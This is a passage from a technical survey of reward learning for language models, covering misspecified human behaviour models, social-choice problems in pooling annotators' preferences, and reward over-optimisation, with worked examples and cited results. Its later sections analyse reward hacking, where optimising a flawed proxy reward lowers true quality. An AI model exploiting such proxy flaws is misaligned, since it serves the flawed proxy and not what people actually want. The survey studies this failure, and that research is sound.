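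No one follows any of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate worked out which departures from them are harmless, given unlimited data. They used two standards. The first requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the second requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
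|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour that includes every action but favours the optimal ones | A different degree of randomness |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A different weight on the bonus |
| Optimality | None | None |

None of the models tolerates a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities under either standard.

In these results, the reward can be any Markov reward, but developers often assume a narrower class, such as linear or sparse rewards. An inference fails when two rewards with different optimal policies lead to the same behaviour, one through the assumed model and the other through the person's actual decision process. If the full set of rewards contains no such pair, neither does any subset, so Skalse and Abate conclude that their positive results also hold for narrower classes.

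That conclusion also requires some reward in the subset to reproduce the observed behaviour, which their proof takes for granted. Suppose there are two actions and the subset allows only reward gaps of 1 and −1. A Boltzmann model then predicts that people choose the first action 73% or 27% of the time. Someone twice as sensitive to rewards as the model assumes would choose the better action 88% of the time, which matches neither prediction. The closest-fitting reward still identifies the better action here, but the theorem does not guarantee this in general.

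A negative result may not hold for a subset of rewards, because the subset may leave out the pairs that cause the failure. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are non-zero for only one transition, and argue that a wrong discount may then be harmless because it no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true in deterministic environments, but not in general. Suppose a risky route reaches the reward in one step half the time and otherwise never, while a safe route always reaches it in three steps. The safe route is better only if γ² exceeds 0.5, so the discount still affects which route is optimal.

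A guarantee for the subset requires that the true reward belongs to it and that the learner searches only within it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most of their negative results hold for every true reward, because for each one, another reward fits the same behaviour but differs in an important way. A learner that searches outside the subset could select that other reward. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being in the subset, a guarantee proved for the subset holds with at least 95% probability.

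Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For small changes in behaviour, their proof relies on the special case of rewards close to zero. For example, if a person chooses one of two options 50.1% of the time, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. A class that contains only rewards with clear gaps excludes this case, but it also excludes the true rewards of people who are nearly indifferent.

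## One reward for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats a dataset as the noisy choices of one person with one reward. Real datasets pool the choices of many annotators, who may disagree because they value different things. Fitting one reward to all their choices combines their preferences, much as an election combines votes. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers ways to test the result.

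### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose five people rank three responses. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Three of the five then prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. A reward that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majority preferences have no matching reward exactly when they contain a cycle like this one, called a Condorcet cycle. In any longer cycle, some three of the responses also form a cycle.

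Bradley–Terry fitting still returns a reward. If people compare all pairs equally often, the likelihood is highest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the fitted reward ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that this is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule. In the example, C wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and A 40%. The fitted reward is 0.27 higher for C than for B, and 0.27 higher for B than for A.

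The cycle does not put any policy out of reach of an unrestricted reward class. The class can still reach what social choice theorists call the maximal lottery, a mix of responses that no other mix beats in a head-to-head vote. Here the lottery gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy is uniform, a reward that puts B 0.11 above both A and C produces this lottery. However, Bradley–Terry fitting does not produce that reward.

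| Policy, β = 0.1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Optimum for the Bradley–Terry fit | 0.4% | 6% | 93% |
| Maximal lottery | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Three of the five people prefer B to C, yet the fitted policy gives C about 15 times as often as B. A policy that always gave B would win 59% of votes against the fitted policy, counting each tie as half a win. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, C has the highest average value, so favouring C is right if the goal is to maximise average value.

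### People and responses as vectors

The linear reward class adds another difficulty because it cannot produce every ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as linear social choice. Each response, or candidate, has a known feature vector x. Each person, or voter, has their own weight vector and ranks the candidates by the weighted sum of each candidate's features. A rule takes everyone's rankings and returns one weight vector θ, whose weighted sums give a single ranking of the candidates.

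A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it without ties. For example, if length is the only feature, no feasible ranking puts a medium-length answer first.

Ge and colleagues test rules against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the learned reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward produces that ranking.

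The second axiom includes the word "feasible" because a majority ranking may be infeasible even when every voter's own ranking is feasible. Suppose there are three features, and each of three voters cares mainly about a different one. Six candidates each score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. A seventh, the compromise, scores 1/4 on all three. Each voter ranks the compromise second, behind the candidate that scores 1 on their favourite feature, so it beats every other candidate by at least two votes to one. But a linear reward gives the compromise (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the other six candidates gets the full absolute value of that weight, so no linear reward can rank the compromise above all six.

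### A unanimous preference reversed

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality when people compare all pairs equally often, because if everyone prefers one response to another, the first wins more comparisons. Ge and colleagues prove that linear rewards can violate it. In their linear setting, a rule that adds up a penalty for each disagreement with a voter fails both axioms if the penalty is strictly convex, or if it is convex and never decreases as the reward gap in the wrong direction grows. These rules include the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

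The proof uses six candidates. Three of them, a, b and c, have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of voters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the rewards of these three candidates equally, which requires a positive weight on the first feature and zero weight on the second.

The other three candidates, a′, b′ and c′, are near-copies of a, b and c. Each scores slightly lower on the first feature, and c′ also scores slightly higher on the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the majority because they value the second feature highly and the minority because they dislike the first. Adding such close copies hardly changes the best weights, so the second feature still has almost no weight. The fitted reward therefore penalises c′ for its lower score on the first feature and gives it almost no credit for its higher score on the second.

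In the table's numerical version, two-thirds of voters have the weights (1, 3) and the rest have (−1, 0). The best Bradley–Terry weights are about (0.42, 0.09).

| Candidate | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
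| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but training at β = 0.1 cuts the odds of c′ against c by about a third. The fit also breaks pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's ranking is feasible and differs from the fitted one only in the order of c and c′.

The published proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), which would put c above c′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains a wrong weight vector and that the theorem still holds after the correction.

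In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the reversal and show that four candidates are enough to produce it. Voters disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs in the table. For each of these pairs, a large reward gap in either direction contradicts some voters, so the disagreements limit the size of the weights. With the weights limited, pairs whose features differ a lot influence the direction of θ far more than pairs whose features barely differ, such as the one unanimous pair. An explicit cap on the weights can cause the same failure even with a single voter.

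The same explanation suggests that the damage is small in examples of this kind. If the voters' scores measure how much they care, everyone finds c and c′ almost equally good. The theorem shows that reversals can happen, but not how often or how much harm they do.

### Using majorities instead

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the reward only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. This satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, which no linear rule can satisfy if it uses only the direction of each majority. Their proof again uses a compromise candidate that wins every majority vote but cannot come first, so the rule must rank some other candidate above it. Whichever candidate that is, the same majorities could have come from voters who all prefer the compromise to it.

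A rule that works must therefore also take into account which preferences are unanimous. The proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, starts from each candidate's Copeland score, which is the number of other candidates it beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the remaining candidate with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward can put there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. A linear program can check each candidate, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of candidates.

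The rule satisfies both axioms and two more: a candidate that most voters rank first comes first, and the winner stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. But the rule is not separable, so two groups of voters may each produce the same ranking separately and a different one when combined. The guarantees assume that every voter's ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule outperforms existing RLHF methods.

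These rules also treat people's reported preferences as their true preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which rules give people no reason to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. This rule never reverses a unanimous preference, but it ignores everyone else's preferences.

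### Richer rewards or better data

Developers usually fit rewards by minimising a loss, so Hollender and Kraiczy looked for ways to restore Pareto optimality while still minimising a loss. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of judging responses against a list of principles. Violating Pareto optimality then means giving a higher reward to a response that is worse on every principle. They acknowledge that Pareto optimality matters less with many human raters, who seldom all agree.

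A larger reward class does not guarantee Pareto optimality. It can provably fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The same is conjectured for transformers.

However, the counterexamples need more candidates as the reward class grows. The construction for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 candidates, and the one for networks of width 100 needs about 1.5 million. For any set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each response its own score, which would restore Pareto optimality on that set, but the polynomial might still rank new responses badly.

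Changing the comparisons works better, at least in theory. Suppose the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Each voter's part of the loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, tilting it towards that preference without changing its length would reduce its angle to every voter's weights, and so reduce the loss. The best fit therefore reverses no unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared.

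Developers can make the differences equal in length by rescaling them in the loss, but covering every direction is much harder when there are hundreds or thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy ran no experiments and leave open how many comparisons a real dataset would need. Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable there. If 51% of voters have one set of weights and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% completely.

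### Measuring the violations

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a separate correction, called slack, to each candidate's score. A linear program finds the weights and the smallest total slack that satisfy both axioms by a chosen margin. If the majorities form cycles, the program drops enough majority preferences to break them but keeps all the unanimous ones. Unlike the Copeland rule, this method works even if the voters' rankings are not feasible.

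They concede that a developer cannot use the slack in practice, because a new response has none. Only the weights carry over, and without the slack they may violate the axioms again. A second program therefore also penalises the weights for each pair on which they fall short of the margin.

The researchers tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people ranked AI-written statements on topics for deliberation. Each trial sampled 500 questions, each with four statements ranked by five people. An existing language model turned each question and statement into 768 features. They discarded the slack and counted how many preferences the weights alone reversed.

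| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty on the weights | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Bradley–Terry fitting thus reversed some unanimous preferences on real data, though it reversed majority preferences about ten times as often. The improvement is probably smaller on new questions, because the paper's main results count violations on the same rankings that the programs fitted, and the programs had 768 weights to fit 1,500 independent gaps between statements. A test on held-out questions would show how much of the improvement carries over.

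### From a ranking to a policy

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that both axioms concern only the order of the rewards, which does not determine the policy under a KL penalty. Rewards that rank responses in the same order have the same optimal policies without the penalty, but generally not with it, even if β can vary. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, but with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the second response gets a probability of 24% under the first set and 44% under the second.

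Any weights that produce the Copeland ranking satisfy the Copeland rule, so the developer still has to decide how large the gaps in reward between responses should be. Bradley–Terry fitting determines these gaps, but when people disagree, the size of a gap partly reflects how evenly they are divided.

### Adding more options

The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to longer lists makes each response's chance of being chosen proportional to exp(r). This also assumes that the ratio between two responses' chances does not depend on what else is on the list, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this is wrong for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog", but a model that gives the three words equal rewards predicts that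 only a third will.

This error can reverse a learned ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of response and 40% prefer another, and each list contains two responses of the first type and one of the second. The majority splits evenly between its two responses, so the three responses are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. To match these shares, the fitted reward must be higher for the less popular type, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If each list had contained one response of each type, the fitted reward would have been higher for the more popular type, by ln(6/4), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, the reward fitted to the three-response lists multiplies the odds of a less popular response against a more popular one by 18, while the reward fitted to pairs divides those odds by 58.

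A good reference policy makes this problem worse, because it fills the lists with popular responses that compete with one another. Xu and colleagues prove a formula for the case of two types of response. Under that formula, if the reference policy produces the popular type 80% of the time and each list has four responses, the ranking reverses unless more than 66% of people prefer that type.

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The researchers trained a reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, and it picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then trained another on 800 lists, each with one GPT-3.5 answer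 and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model now scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher and did worse than chance on the test pairs. The researchers present results for only one prompt but report that others gave similar results.

The error comes from the assumed link between rewards and choices. Enlarging the reward class would not fix it, because the class already contains a reward with the right order. Standard RLHF and DPO avoid this particular failure by using pairwise comparisons.

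### How much average utility is lost

Even when people compare pairs of responses and the reward class is unrestricted, the fitted reward may not favour the response with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(s(u₁ − u₂)), where s is how sensitive choices are to utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 1 means that the method loses no average utility.

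RLHF can lose utility because choices barely reflect how much stronger one strong preference is than another. Let s = 5, and suppose 40% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, while 60% value A at 0 and B at 0.4. The first group chooses A almost every time, and the second chooses B 88% of the time. Overall, people choose B in 53% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for B. But A's average utility is 0.40 and B's is 0.24. Without a penalty, RLHF always gives B and loses 40% of the attainable utility.

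If each person makes only one comparison, no method can detect the mistake, because people would choose B just as often if everyone valued it 0.025 above A, and B would then be the better response. Gölz and colleagues prove that any method using one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about s/2. At s = 5 the exact bound is 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the attainable utility.

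Unlike RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback fits no reward. It searches for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit beats in a head-to-head vote. Without that limit, it returns the maximal lottery.

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | between about s and a multiple of s² | about s/2 |
| With a KL limit | at least exponential in s, or unbounded | about s/2 |

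The unbounded case can occur when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. These are worst cases over populations, reference policies and KL limits, so RLHF may do much better on a particular task.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, listed for ICLR 2026) argues that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. It studies a version that clips the fitted rewards, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses people compare and the reference policy's distribution. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows like s × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the compared responses are drawn from the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of s, the best possible rate.

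The two results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow the mismatch that Oko and colleagues limit. The practical question is how large the mismatch is when the comparisons include responses from other models. If some response is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output, B must be at least 6.9. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, but about s/2 of the worst-case distortion remains if each person makes only one comparison.

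## What happens when a misspecified reward is optimised harder

A smaller β makes the policy follow the fitted reward more closely, which helps only where that reward is right. In the three-response example, people like A best and C least, but every reward in the class gives A and C the same score. At β = 1 the penalty kept every policy fairly close to the reference policy. The table shows how the expected true reward changes as β shrinks. The reference policy scores 0.828 at every β.

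| Reward that training optimises | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.105 | 1.233 | 1.371 | 1.386 |
| Fitted, all pairs compared equally often | 0.863 | 0.899 | 1.078 | 1.099 |
| Fitted, only A and B compared | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.704 | 0.693 |

With the true reward, the policy ends up always giving A. With the reward fitted to all pairs, the policy always gives B, which is the best the class allows. With the reward fitted only to the pair A and B, the policy gives A half the time and C the other half.

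Both parts of the loss grow as β falls from 1 to near 0. For the policy fitted to A and B, the loss from the class rises from 0.134 to 0.288, and the loss from the fit rises from 0.052 to 0.405. Near β = 0, only the sign of the fitted gap matters. The policy always gives B if fewer than 7/9 of the comparisons involving B are against A, and splits between A and C if the share is higher. Moving that share from 77% to 79% would therefore cut the expected true reward from 1.099 to 0.693.

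A short calculation shows when harder optimisation helps. For one prompt, write r for the true reward, r̂ for the fitted one and u for 1/β. The optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(u r̂), and differentiating its expected true reward gives

d E[r] / du = Cov( r, r̂ ),

where the covariance is over responses from the current policy. Harder optimisation raises the true reward as long as the two rewards agree, on average, about the responses the policy now gives. When only A and B are compared, the covariance is negative from the start. More often it starts out positive and turns negative later, so the true reward rises and then falls. The fall is known as over-optimisation or reward hacking.

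### A true part and a spurious part

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models the disagreement by splitting the fitted reward in two:

r̂(x,y) = α q(x,y) + (1 − α) s(x,y).

Here q is the probability that the response is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true part. The optimum is then

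π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( α q(x,y)/β ) × exp( (1 − α) s(x,y)/β ).

Among equally acceptable responses, the last factor favours those with a high s. As β shrinks, the responses with the highest s dominate the factor's average, however rare they are under the reference policy.

In Gans's example, the reference policy gives two ordinary responses 49% of the time each and a third response 2% of the time. Their acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and α = 0.6, so the fitted rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the reference policy because the reward ranks the two common responses correctly and the third is rare. Gans gives the values at the two ends of the range, and the closed form gives those in between.

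| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 74.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 82.4% |
| β = 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 86.2% |
| β = 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 78.4% |
| β = 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| β near 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Training first removes the mediocre second response, which is an improvement. Once that response is nearly gone, the only choice left is between the first and the third, and the reward is wrong about which is better. Below β ≈ 0.008, the policy is worse than the reference.

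Gans suggests a larger penalty when the reward may be wrong. He also argues for leaving the model as it is and choosing among its samples at deployment, at least when objectives may change. That argument assumes the chooser knows the real objective. If the chooser instead used the faulty reward to pick from 100 samples, it would return the third response 87% of the time.

### Low average error, high regret

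The faulty reward in this example would do well in an ordinary test because the response it overrates rarely comes up. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), whose authors include Skalse and Abate, studies how far a low test error can be trusted. It measures a policy's regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution D is safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if, for every reward model whose average error under D is at most ε (as a fraction of the true reward's range), every policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L. Otherwise, D allows an error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error but one of its optimal policies has high regret.

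Without a penalty, any D that covers every option is safe once ε is small enough, but the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest option. For a single prompt with a single choice of response, the sufficient condition comes to about

ε < 0.7 × L × (smallest probability under D).

The paper proves that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has probability at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and no test could confirm an error that small.

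If ε is fixed in advance, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L and D gives a total probability of less than ε to everything that policy does. A reward model can then overrate what the bad policy does, be right everywhere else, and still have a small average error. The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in very many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain hardly any examples of most of them. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no behaviour in common, no distribution is safe, because D cannot give more than ε probability to each of them.

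With a penalty, a small enough error guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference policy if D covers everything and the reference policy is not already optimal. But for any fixed ε and penalty weight, D is still unsafe if it gives too little probability to the behaviour of some worst-case policy. A further theorem covers RLHF with a KL penalty and comparisons drawn from the reference policy. The same problem arises there whenever each prompt has a bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

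The closed form shows why the KL penalty does not rule this out. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a true reward of 0, while all others have a reward of 1. For the optimal policy at β = 0.1 to produce that response 90% of the time, its fitted reward must exceed the others by 0.1 × (ln 9 + ln 10⁹), or 2.3. The fitted reward is wrong by 3.3 on that response, which adds only 3.3 billionths to the average error. At β = 1, it adds 24 billionths. Making the response ten times rarer divides its weight in the average by ten but raises the required error by only β ln 10.

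These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, not that training would find it, and the researchers call them only weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. The definition also allows any function as the reward model, while a restricted class may contain none of the functions the proof builds. With a linear reward, for example, overrating one rare response also raises the score of every response with similar features, including common ones, where the error would show up. But a class that is too narrow may contain no reward with low error.

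### Missing comparisons and missing functions

An error from too few comparisons and an error from a restricted class can look alike in the final policy.

Suppose the class is unrestricted and people compare only A and B. The data don't determine C's score, so training might end at C. Comparing B with C as well would determine it, and the optimum near β = 0 would be A, with a reward of 1.386. In the restricted class, the same extra comparisons can raise the reward from 0.693 to 1.099, but nothing can raise it to 1.386 while A and C must have the same score.

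To tell the two causes apart, a developer can collect more comparisons among the trained policy's responses and refit the reward. If the error on new pairs of these responses remains after many such comparisons, the class is more likely the cause. In Gans's example, comparisons drawn from the reference policy would pair the third response with another only 4% of the time, so comparisons from the trained policy would reveal the error much sooner.

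### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

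The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

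Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, no proxy of any size did much better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

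At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also rule out simple noise as the whole explanation. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then each unit of proxy gain brings, on average,

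Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

units of true gain. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. That fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind can slow the true reward's rise but cannot make it fall. A fall requires errors of another kind, such as those concentrated in unusual responses.

The experiment does not separate the effect of limited data from that of a restricted class, since every proxy was smaller than the gold model and had limited data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss is due to their size or their data. If so, held-out loss predicts how much damage optimisation will do, but not whether more comparisons would reduce it.

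Methods that skip the reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in d. Smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length, as one would expect of a narrow implicit reward class. Correcting for length in the objective did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

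Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, which was how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt. If the KL divergence is at most K, no method can gain more than

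σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The K term holds because raising the average of a normally distributed reward by a given amount takes a KL divergence proportional to the square of that amount. The M term comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and responses that nobody compared are worth only the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a proxy that achieve the same growth rate, whether or not people's choices are noisy.

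Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. If comparisons for one prompt give no information about another, p is 1/1,000, and a KL divergence beyond about 6.4 brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons would then raise the ceiling by only 17%. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward for every proxy size, and fit better than curves that grow linearly or with the square root of M.

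The theory doesn't restrict the reward to a class, so its only source of error is limited data. If the class omits the true reward, the gain should eventually level off, however many comparisons people supply. A curve as flat as √(log M) is hard to distinguish from one that is starting to level off, so the good fit is not strong evidence that the proxies' classes were adequate.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

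The analysis so far covers exact optima, where a better reward means a better policy. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, and then the most accurate reward may not be the most useful. Accuracy is the usual measure of a reward model, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it counts only how many pairs the model ranks correctly, while learning speed also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

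Gradient ascent raises a response's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the average, so the policy hardly changes if all the likely responses have nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken over responses from the current policy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

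A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to all the likely responses. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others.

To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B against several reward models, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, and put all rewards on the same scale. They also made one reward model by compressing the gaps between ground-truth rewards without changing their ranking.

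| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the ground truth did worse than training on one of the learned models. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general, because these figures come from a handful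 of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward.

Reward model accuracy mattered more as training went on. With learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling has no gradient that a reward model could flatten, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

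The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. A reward model that separates one policy's likely responses may give nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, different policies did best with different reward models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, much of that gain did not reflect real improvement.

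### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about whatever the data leave open. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy π that maximises

min over r in R of { loss(r) + η ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) }.

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under r, η is a small weight, and "base" is a policy that the data cover well, such as one that gives the preferred responses in the dataset. For each candidate policy, an imagined adversary picks a reward that fits the choices reasonably well but makes the policy look bad, so a policy that relies on responses nobody compared will score badly.

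If the reward class is convex, or nearly convex in a technical sense, the maximisation and minimisation can be done in either order. The closed form then solves the inner maximisation, and the adversary's term reduces to −ηβ log π(y|x), averaged over responses from the base policy, plus a constant. The method becomes DPO with an added term that rewards imitating the base policy.

Liu and colleagues' smallest example has one recorded choice, of a over b, and a third response, c, that nobody compared. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but does not determine how to divide the rest between a and c, so it may give the worthless c half the time. With the imitation term added, the policy always gives a. They also found that DPO with the imitation term outperformed plain DPO on standard chat benchmarks for two series of language models.

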